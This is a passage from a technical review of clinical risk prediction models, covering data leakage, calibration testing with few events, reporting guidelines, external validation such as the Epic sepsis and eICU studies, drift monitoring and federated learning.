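The largest effect, 2.4 points, came from target encoding, which replaces each category with the average outcome of its patients. Sharma used a category unrelated to the outcome. With about 50 rows per category, the leak added 0.6 points. With two, it added 5.9, because half of each average was then the patient's own outcome. Health records contain many diagnosis codes that only a few patients share, so this leak could be severe there.

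Oversampling before the data are split can do far more damage. The near-perfect predictions of preterm birth mentioned earlier came from a public set of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, only 38 of which were from preterm births. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) attributed those results to oversampling before splitting. Balancing the two groups takes 224 synthetic recordings, so about 85% of the preterm cases in a typical test fold would be blends of the same 38 recordings. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) reports that its researchers reproduced the methods of 11 papers but could not replicate the high scores.

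*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates the problem of repeated records with four hypothetical people, each with ten identical records of their walking speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. When the records are split at random, a model can recognise each person by their speed and is 100% accurate, but accuracy is only about 50% when whole people are held out. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* cites a brain-scan study in which splitting by image instead of by patient raised accuracy by 30% to 50%. The same can happen in hospital tables when one person has several admissions.

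Splitting the data correctly does not prevent leakage from variables recorded too late. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using only the billing codes for the same admission. They tested on later admissions and removed patients who also appeared in the training data. The AUC was still 0.97 to 0.98, because staff finalise these codes after discharge. Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. Of 92 published models that used the MIMIC databases to predict an outcome of the same admission, 37 used such codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it. Flags that mark a diagnosis as present on admission are not a safe fix, since coders also add them afterwards. Ramadan and colleagues advise using the time when the record system stored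 each value.

The study of very-low-birth-weight infants may have the same problem. Its researchers correctly selected predictors using only the training infants. But four of the 11 predictors, including a severe clotting disorder and a bowel disease, counted as present if doctors diagnosed them at any time up to the assessment, which could be well after admission. The network's test C-index of 0.86 may therefore be higher than it would be using only information known on the first day.

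Tuning on the test set is the easiest way to leak information by accident. Suppose 20 versions of a network all have a true AUC of 0.80, and the modeller tries each one on a test set with 20 events. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 0.91 on average. Their errors are correlated because all the versions are tested on the same patients, but even with a correlation of 0.8, the best score would average about 0.85. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that a developer who has looked at the data can leak information without any code, since that knowledge influences the choice of model.

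Leaks persist in current work. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites a count of at least 294 affected studies in 17 fields. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Significant Fibrosis in Steatotic Liver Disease* reports imputing missing values before splitting the data and acknowledges that its results may be optimistic. *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* removed variables recorded after diagnosis but discarded most of the healthy women before splitting. Discarding them gave the test set an artificial event rate, so the test cannot show whether the predicted risks are right for real patients, although it put no copies of test patients in the training set.

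### Judging calibration with few events

A common rule is that a test set should have at least 100 patients with the outcome. Ebrahim followed it when setting the main size of the simulated test sets. Researchers can also work backwards from the precision they want. For the observed-to-expected ratio, Sadatsafavi and colleagues give the usual variance of its logarithm as (1 − π)/(number of events), which leads to

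n = (1 − π) / (π × SE²)

An interval from 0.8 to 1.25 around a ratio of 1 requires a standard error of 0.114, which takes about 700 patients at an event rate of 10% and about 2,500 at 3%, with 70 to 75 events in both cases. Estimating the calibration slope precisely usually takes more patients. The free software *pmvalsampsize*, which Collins and colleagues recommend, does these calculations for several measures.

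A team with 30 events in total cannot meet any of these targets. It can still report a cross-validated calibration slope with its interval, which may rule out extreme overconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is also biased upward in small samples. It averages absolute gaps between predicted and observed risk, so chance errors in different groups cannot cancel out. Suppose 200 patients fall into ten groups of 20 and the model correctly predicts a risk close to 10% for all of them. Chance alone would give an average gap of about 5 percentage points, and still 1.7 points with 2,000 patients. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the size of this bias can differ between models, so the model with the lower ECE may not be the better calibrated one. The paper's debiased ECE subtracts an estimate of the bias, though *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration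 metrics* (2025) notes that the result can be slightly negative. Groups of equal size also reduce the bias compared with risk bands of equal width, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in image data.

Medical researchers more often use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. It sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected events:

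statistic = Σ (observed − expected)² / (n × r × (1 − r))

Here n is the number of patients in a group and r is their average predicted risk. A large statistic is evidence of miscalibration, but a small one may only mean there are too few patients to detect it.

The pneumonia model from the first section had a calibration slope of 0.5. If its cohort had 48 patients instead of 480, in the same proportions, the four groups of 12 would have 3, 4, 8 and 9 cases, where the model predicts 1.2, 2.4, 9.6 and 10.8. The statistic is 8.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the test does not reject this badly overconfident model at the usual 0.05 level. The Cox test rejects it, with a p-value of about 0.03. It is better at detecting errors in the calibration slope and the constant in the same equation because it checks only whether the slope is 1 and the constant is 0.

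The Hosmer-Lemeshow test can miss a model's faults even in large samples. In *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), a model missed a slightly curved effect, and the test detected the problem in only 17% of samples of 5,000. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, compared the test with more than 20 others and recommend five that were consistently more powerful. They also report that nearly every test failed to flag a model of low birth weight with missing interactions.

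Ebrahim's simulations with known true risks covered 11 tests, applied to the predictions of regression models and pretrained networks. The false-positive rates were generally close to the intended 5%. The tests differed more in how often they found real miscalibration, in test sets that mostly had between 50 and 300 expected events:

| Test | What it checks | Detected when the average error was 1 point | Detected when it was 5 points |
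|---|---|---|---|
| Hosmer-Lemeshow | Gaps in ten risk groups | 35% | 94% |
| Cox | Intercept and slope | 40% to 42% | 98% |
| GiViTI | A flexible calibration curve | 40% to 42% | 98% |
| EDGE | Typical patterns in the gaps between groups | 40% to 42% | 98% |

The le Cessie-van Houwelingen test, which also uses the patients' predictor values, detected 56% of the 1-point errors. The Osius-Rojek test is one of the five that Ebrahim and El-Kotory recommend, but it was one of the least sensitive here. The results probably differ because their benchmark tested regressions on the data used to fit them, where fitting guarantees that the average risk is right and only the shape can be wrong.

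All of these tests missed many small errors, so a p-value above 0.05 is weak evidence of good calibration. A calibration curve and slope, both with intervals, are more informative because they show which errors the data can rule out.

### Which measures to report

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, assessed 32 measures and recommend four things for every study:

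- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve, which plots it over a range of treatment thresholds
- a plot of the predicted risks, shown separately for patients with and without the outcome

They judged each measure by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no model can be expected to score better than one that gives the correct risks. It should also either measure only statistical performance or weigh the consequences of wrong decisions correctly. Seventeen measures met both criteria and 14 met one. The F1 score, a popular summary of how well a model finds cases, met neither. Accuracy, F1 and the other classification measures are improper at most thresholds that doctors would use. For example, with a rare outcome and the default cut-off of 50%, a model trained on rebalanced data can have a higher F1 score than one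 with correct risks because it labels more patients as high-risk.

Researchers disagree mainly about the AUC. Several call it misleading for rare outcomes, because a model can have a high AUC even though most of the patients it flags are healthy. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which ignores correctly identified healthy patients. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUC was never meant to reflect the harm errors cause, and that sparing healthy patients treatment matters in medicine. The precision-recall area also depends on the event rate. A model no better than chance scores about 0.03 when 3% of patients have the outcome and 0.30 when 30% do, so results are hard to compare between hospitals with different event rates.

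Minus and colleagues' results support keeping the AUC, since its bias did not depend on how rare the outcome was. But the critics are right that the AUC alone gives little information about how a model would perform in practice. With a small dataset, the more pressing problem is that all four recommended items are imprecise, and a decision curve or calibration plot without intervals can hide this.

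### What the guidelines ask for and what studies do

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting clinical risk models. Researchers who follow it must explain their sample size, how they divided the data between development and testing, and which measures of discrimination, calibration and clinical utility they used. If they rebalanced the outcome, they must also give their reasons and describe any later recalibration.

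PROBAST+AI, a tool from 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a study's results can be trusted. It has 16 questions about how the researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis.

Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice for medical devices in 2021. One requires test data to be independent of training data and lists patients, sites and data collection methods as possible sources of dependence. Keeping all of a patient's data in the same fold removes the dependence from shared patients, but removing the dependence from shared sites and collection methods requires data from elsewhere.

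Reviews show that many clinical prediction models are not tested adequately. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 studies. Twenty-four reported discrimination from internal validation, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.97, but only 15 reported calibration and only three reported a decision curve. The reviewers used the original PROBAST and rated the risk of bias as low in eight studies, unclear in ten and high in 11, mainly because of the analysis.

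Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies in *Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children* and rated most as having a high risk of bias. Eight studies used the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, three of them as their only check of calibration. Four other studies did not report calibration. In two studies that tested on held-out children, the AUC of a logistic regression fell from 0.87 in development to 0.78 and 0.76.

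Following a reporting guideline does not guarantee a sound analysis. Bozhbanbayeva and colleagues completed the TRIPOD+AI checklist for their study of very-low-birth-weight infants, and they disclosed that some of the diagnoses could have been made later in the hospital stay.

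## What happens when the model is used at another hospital?

At another hospital, a risk model usually ranks patients less well than it did where it was developed, and its predicted risks are often too high or too extreme. Internal validation can reveal the part of this drop in performance that comes from overfitting, but not the part that comes from differences in patients, measurement or care, because it only uses patients from the same source. External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from another place, period or setting.

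### Telling overfitting from dataset shift

The chance patterns that an overfitted model learns don't hold for new patients at any hospital, including the one where it was developed. Using the model at another hospital can add a second problem, dataset shift, which is a change between development and use in who the patients are or how staff measure and treat them. Even a pattern that was real at the first hospital may then be absent at the second.

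| Cause | Calibration slope | Average predicted risk | Visible in internal validation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Below 1 | Usually about right | Yes |
| Better care than at the development hospital | About 1 | Too high | No |
| Noisier measurement of predictors | Below 1 | Can be right or wrong | No |
| Predictors with weaker effects | Below 1 | Can be right or wrong | No |
| Patients who resemble each other more | About 1 | About right, but the AUC falls | No |

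If better care at the new hospital halves every patient's odds of dying, the calibration intercept is −0.69, the slope is still 1, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has an actual risk of 11%. A different event rate doesn't harm calibration if the model's predictors explain the difference. For example, if the new hospital has older patients and the model includes age, the model's average prediction rises with the event rate.

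The calibration slope depends on how accurately the new hospital measures the predictors. If a model has one predictor and the new hospital measures it with random error whose variance is half that of the true values, a difference of 1 unit between two recorded values reflects a true difference of only 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 units on average. The slope therefore falls to about 0.67.

The AUC can fall at another hospital even when every predicted risk is correct. If half the patients have a 5% risk and half have a 50% risk, a model that predicts each patient's risk correctly has an AUC of 0.78. At a hospital where the two risks are 10% and 20%, the AUC is 0.60 even if the predictions are still correct.

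A calibration slope below 1 at another hospital does not show the cause by itself, but comparing it with the slope from internal validation helps. If cross-validation gives 0.95 and the external test gives 0.70, overfitting explains little of the error.

### An intensive care model in 205 other hospitals

Careful testing on data from the hospital where a model was developed can miss a lot, as a recent neural network shows. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) describes a network that predicts death in hospital for patients who have already spent 48 hours in intensive care. The network represents each stay as a graph, with one node for the visit and one for each vital sign or laboratory test. Each measurement is a link that carries its time and value.

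The network was trained on 14,172 stays at a Boston hospital, 1,860 of which ended in death. This is not a small dataset, but the network had many more parameters (223,121) than training stays. It was tested on 3,038 other stays from the same years (2008 to 2016), 10,895 later stays, and 54,696 stays at 205 hospitals in eICU, an American database from 2014 and 2015. No eICU patients were used for training or recalibration.

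Deaths and survivors appeared about equally often in the network's training, though only 13% of the patients died. According to the formula for rebalanced data, this multiplies the predicted odds by about 6.6, so a true risk of 12% becomes about 47%. In eICU, where 11.9% of patients died, the network's Brier score was 0.174. Predicting an 11.9% risk for every patient would have scored a better (lower) 0.105.

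Uddin and colleagues then fitted a logistic recalibration to 3,037 held-out Boston stays. In the Boston test sets, this brought the calibration intercept to within 0.05 of 0 and the slope to between 0.90 and 0.98. In eICU, the Brier score improved to 0.088, but the slope was only 0.72, which means the predictions were overconfident. Most of that overconfidence did not appear in the Boston test sets, even in patients admitted years after the training period.

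| Result | Network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in Boston, latest patients | 0.896 | 0.903 |
| AUC in eICU | 0.809 | 0.819 |
| Brier score in eICU before recalibration | 0.174 | 0.086 |
| Brier score in eICU after recalibration | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Calibration slope in eICU after recalibration | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Calibration intercept in eICU after recalibration | −0.08 | −0.40 |

The trees had the better slope, but their risks were too high on average. Their intercept of −0.40 means that a predicted 20% was really about 14%. The network's average risk was nearly right, but its individual risks were too extreme. If it was correct at a risk of 12%, a predicted 60% was really about 43%. The two models had the same Brier score and similar decision curves, so neither was clearly better calibrated. Recalibrating the trees on Boston patients did not help elsewhere and slightly worsened their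 Brier score.

Some of the trouble probably came from differences in how hospitals recorded data. Staff recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, for 99% of the Boston patients but only 65% of those in eICU. The network's AUC was 0.852 in eICU patients with the score and 0.775 in those without it, though the two groups also differed in other ways. Some hospitals reported C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in milligrams per decilitre and others in milligrams per litre, so the researchers had to correct a tenfold difference.

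The logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.887 in the latest Boston patients to 0.729 in eICU, even though it is a simple model. One possible reason is that it had a column marking whether each measurement was missing. The Glasgow Coma Scale score was missing for about 1% of Boston patients but a third of eICU patients, so the model's weight for a missing score was fitted on few patients and then applied to many.

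An earlier version of the network could distinguish a heart rate from an oxygen level only by the size of the numbers. Specifying which variable each node represented and scaling each variable separately raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.06 in Boston and by 0.11 in the external test on eICU. The AUC also varied more between training seeds in eICU, with a standard deviation of 0.009 compared with 0.002 in Boston.

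The network still ranked patients better than APACHE IVa, an established severity score. Among the 48,184 eICU stays with an APACHE IVa prediction, the average of five networks had an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.788 for APACHE IVa.

### A diabetes model moved between surveys

A model can look overconfident when researchers change how they define the outcome. Pall and colleagues built their diabetes model, which used boosted trees, on 15,685 people in NHANES, a US survey that examines people and takes blood samples. They tested it on 1.3 million people in BRFSS, a telephone survey. The AUC fell from 0.794 in nested cross-validation to 0.717.

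In NHANES, people counted as having diabetes if a blood test showed it, even if no doctor had diagnosed them, while in BRFSS, a telephone survey, only self-reported diagnoses counted. The recorded rate of diabetes was 18.5% in NHANES and 13.3% in BRFSS, and some of that difference is probably undiagnosed disease. Even a perfect model of diabetes would therefore appear to overestimate risk in BRFSS. The share of physically active people also differed, at 25% in one survey and 76% in the other, and Pall and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the surveys measured activity.

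The Brier score in BRFSS was 0.123, worse than the 0.115 from predicting the event rate for everyone. Using the model was better than screening everyone or no one at thresholds from 10% to about 18%, but its net benefit was negative above that. The researchers had also used class weights, which raise predicted risks even when the survey stays the same, so the change of survey may not explain the whole error.

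### Successes, failures and missing calibration

Other recent tests range from near-complete success to failure. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes boosted trees that predict death in neurological intensive care and kept most of their AUC in eICU. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in which a delirium model did well when Mount Sinai, a New York health system, ran it live at a second hospital. *Colorectal Cancer ICU Risk Model Fails External Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of a model that failed in older cancer patients.

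| Predicted outcome | AUC at home | AUC in the external test | External patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium | 0.94 | 0.91 | Second hospital in the same health system |
| Death in neurological intensive care | 0.841 | 0.801 | eICU |
| Death within 28 days, colorectal cancer in intensive care | 0.825 | 0.615 | eICU |

The colorectal cancer model also overestimated risk. Its AUC in the external sample was 0.615, but this estimate is imprecise because the sample was small and had few events. The delirium model's test was easier because its two hospitals belong to one health system.

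The model's success is still notable because its training set was small. In *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on the 1,008 admissions left after random undersampling. Staff at the original hospital see a patient as high-risk when the predicted risk is 55% or more. Only 19% of the patients flagged there had delirium, so the predicted risk is useful for ranking patients but shouldn't be read as a probability.

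Reviews suggest that a moderate loss of discrimination is common. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 28 studies of models that predict low body temperature during surgery. The average C-index was 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. The two averages come from different sets of models, so the gap does not show how much discrimination any one model lost.

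There is much less evidence about calibration. Almost none of the hypothermia studies checked it formally, and *Deep Learning Algorithms for Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (Duan, Chen and Wang, 2026) found no formal calibration checks in studies of low blood pressure during surgery. External tests of any kind can be rare. Only one of 20 validation results in the meta-analysis *The Predictive Value of Machine Learning for Postoperative Delirium in Cardiac Surgery* was external.

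The evidence on neural networks trained on few patients is even more limited. In the most relevant study, the eleven-database comparison described earlier, networks trained on the smaller databases performed worse than simpler models when tested elsewhere.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external failure involved a penalised logistic regression, not a neural network. Epic, a US company that makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, all using the same weights. Independent tests then found AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

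Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could send an alert after a doctor had already suspected an infection. Its developers had also compared its predictions with outcome labels that did not follow the clinical definition of sepsis.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, uses boosted trees that each health system tunes on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table gives the score, from 0 to 100, at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

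| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that detects 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The first version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The improvement does not show how much local tuning helped, because Epic changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis at the same time.

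Local tuning also did not make the scores interchangeable between hospitals. At Michigan, the model needed a cut-off of 14 to detect 60% of cases, so it would have detected fewer with MetroHealth's cut-off of 35.

The results leave out the model's hardest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. Only 2% to 4% of the alerts were right when the researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

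An alert can also make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. The study's definition of sepsis requires doctors to order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level after the new version went live, so this effect was probably small.

### Local testing or broad validation?

Some researchers argue that nobody can validate a model once and for all, so every hospital should test and update it locally. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation, and their results support it because a hospital that knew only the second version's average AUC of about 0.87 could not have predicted whether its own AUC would be 0.82 or 0.92.

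ELDER-ICU, a model for older patients in intensive care, is further evidence that good results at some hospitals do not show that a model's original weights will suit others. *Illness severity assessment of older adults in critical illness* reports that in the first external tests, the model had an AUC of 0.833 at a European hospital, and the number of deaths in American patients was 0.99 times the number predicted. *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (2026) later tested it more widely and reports that retraining on local patients raised the AUC by 0.066 at a site in South Korea and 0.076 at one in China.

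One reason to validate a model across many hospitals is that some hospitals cannot test it themselves. In eICU, 90 of the 205 hospitals had fewer than 100 suitable stays or fewer than 10 deaths, which Uddin and colleagues considered too few to estimate the network's AUC. Broad validation can also stop a poor model before it spreads. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the first Epic model by the time independent results were available.

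Broad validation also makes a small local test more informative, because it shows how much hospitals usually differ. Suppose a hospital expects 20 deaths and has 26, a ratio of 1.3. The standard error of the logarithm of this ratio, s, is about 0.19, so the excess could easily be chance. If the ratio averages 1 across hospitals and its logarithm has a standard deviation of τ, the hospital should keep only a share w of the logarithm it measured:

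w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

With τ = 0.15, w is about 0.4 and the best estimate of the ratio is 1.3^0.4, or about 1.11. The hospital should therefore raise its predicted odds by about 11% instead of 30%. Without tests at many other hospitals, it would have no basis for choosing τ.

A model needs both kinds of test. A broad test shows whether the model is worth considering and how much its performance varies, and a local test shows whether its average predicted risk and treatment cut-off fit one hospital. For a model developed on a few hundred patients, the broad test should come first, because most hospitals would have too few events to reveal that its weights are mostly noise.

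### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the model calculates risks for current patients, but doctors do not see the results. The hospital later compares the calculated risks with the outcomes, which the model could not have influenced. Uddin and colleagues say their network would need a shadow run before any clinical use. The four health systems in the sepsis study did something similar with the old Epic model, which kept scoring patients in the background after the new one took over the alerts.

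A shadow run can also expose errors that a research dataset hides. An earlier version of Uddin and colleagues' network used each patient's total length of stay in intensive care, which is not yet known at 48 hours. They found the error in an audit, and removing that input, along with another small change, lowered the AUC by about 0.02. A shadow run would have had no total length of stay to enter.

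The main drawback is the time required. A hospital with 500 relevant admissions a month and an event rate of 3% has 15 events a month, so collecting 100 events takes almost seven months.

### Updating the model

If the local test shows an error, the simplest remedy is the logistic recalibration described earlier. Both that method and isotonic regression improved ELDER-ICU's calibration across its sites. Recalibration is not enough if the predictors relate to the outcome differently at the new hospital, as they may have at the Asian sites.

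Retraining from scratch can improve the ranking, but with few local events it brings back the overfitting that the hospital was trying to avoid. Incremental training is a compromise that starts from the existing weights and continues with local patients. It improved ELDER-ICU at most of its sites. To keep a network from drifting too far on little evidence, a modeller can penalise the distance from its old weights:

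loss = Σ −log(qᵢ) + λ Σ (wⱼ − wⱼ,old)²

This is a ridge penalty that pulls each weight towards its old value instead of towards zero. If only three local patients take a rare drug, the drug's weight barely moves, but with 3,000 the local data determine it. The modeller still has to choose λ, as with any penalty.

Updating a model also takes staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care*, a review, notes that local retraining improved a delirium model at another hospital, but raises the question of whether health systems can maintain the technical skills, oversight and data quality needed to retrain models repeatedly.

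### Monitoring for drift

Drift is dataset shift over time at the same hospital. New treatments, new laboratory equipment or different referral patterns can make an accurate model less accurate, as happened to the English model of lung disease mentioned earlier.

Drift takes time to detect from patient outcomes. Suppose a hospital applies a model to 300 patients a quarter, with an average predicted risk of 10%. It expects 30 events a quarter, but chance alone would often produce anything from 20 to 40, so only a change of more than about a third would stand out. Over a year it expects 120 events, usually between 100 and 140, so a change of about a sixth would stand out.

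Checking the model's inputs and predictions gives an earlier warning than checking its accuracy, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Every week, it can track the average predicted risk, the typical value of each predictor and the share of missing results. If a laboratory switches units, the jump in that predictor's values appears within days. These checks miss changes in care, however, because better treatment can lower the death rate without changing patients' characteristics on admission. Mount Sinai tracks its delirium model on a live dashboard.

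Monitoring becomes misleading when doctors act on a model's predictions and prevent the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of a complication without treatment, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. The hospital then observes a rate of 20%, and the model appears to overestimate the risk. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 20% but only treats patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, similar patients will no longer get the treatment that protected them. A hospital therefore needs to record who received treatment because of the model. Data from a shadow run, in which doctors don't see the predictions, avoid this problem but become outdated.

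### Training across hospitals without pooling records

Ten hospitals with 30 deaths each have 300 between them, but privacy rules often prevent them from combining their records. Federated learning lets them train one model together while the records stay where they are:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting weights to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model for a short time on its own patients.
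3. The hospitals send back their new weights, and no patient records.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, usually giving larger hospitals more influence, and sends out the result for another round.

For logistic regression, the hospitals can get exactly the same model as they would by pooling their records. Each training step requires only one total per predictor, Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where pᵢ is the patient's predicted risk, yᵢ the outcome and xᵢ the predictor value. Each hospital can calculate these totals for its own patients and send them to the coordinator to be added together. If the hospitals instead train a neural network for several steps between rounds, averaging their weights only approximates training on the pooled records. A small hospital's weights may also have started to fit noise before they are averaged.

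Federated learning reduces overfitting by training on events from several hospitals, but it does not remove the differences between them. If one hospital reports a test in different units, the shared model learns from the wrong values, and the error is harder to find because nobody can look at all the records together. The model's predicted risks may also be too high or too low on average at every hospital unless each has its own intercept. Federated learning does not guarantee privacy either, since weights or totals from a very small hospital can reveal information about individual patients.

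Hospitals that cooperate in this way can also test how well their model works at a hospital it wasn't trained on. With ten hospitals, they train the model on data from nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site. The spread of the ten calibration slopes gives an idea of what to expect at an eleventh hospital, provided it resembles the others.

### Do better predictions improve care?

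There is little evidence that better predictions improve patients' health, and even less that better calibration does. Friedman and colleagues compared a 13-month period before any version of the delirium model was in use with a 13-month period after the latest version went live. Staff found delirium in 4.6% of assessed admissions before (184 of 3,992) and 17.1% after (519 of 3,031).

The rate rose partly because staff had assessed all eligible patients before the model was introduced, and afterwards gave priority to those with high predicted risks. But they also found nearly three times as many cases while doing fewer assessments, which suggests the model helped them use their time well.

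Daily doses of benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, which can harm confused older patients, were lower after deployment. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and other illnesses, but the comparison was not randomised. The two periods were four years apart, and the later patients were sicker and had a median stay of 13 days, compared with 7 for the earlier patients.

At the second Mount Sinai hospital, the detection rate rose from 9% to 20%, but Yesil notes that the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that Nahass and colleagues found fewer inpatient deaths when a model's alerts automatically called an emergency team. This is an association with the alert system as a whole.

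None of these studies isolates the effect of calibration. To do that, a trial would have to give some doctors a model's original risks and others the recalibrated ones, with everything else the same. If recalibration changed the treatment of 6% of patients and lowered those patients' risk of death by 5 percentage points, overall mortality would fall by only 0.3 points, for example from 10% to 9.7%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 155,000 patients in each group. A trial could be much smaller if it measured whether doctors made different treatment decisions, but it would not show whether patients lived longer.
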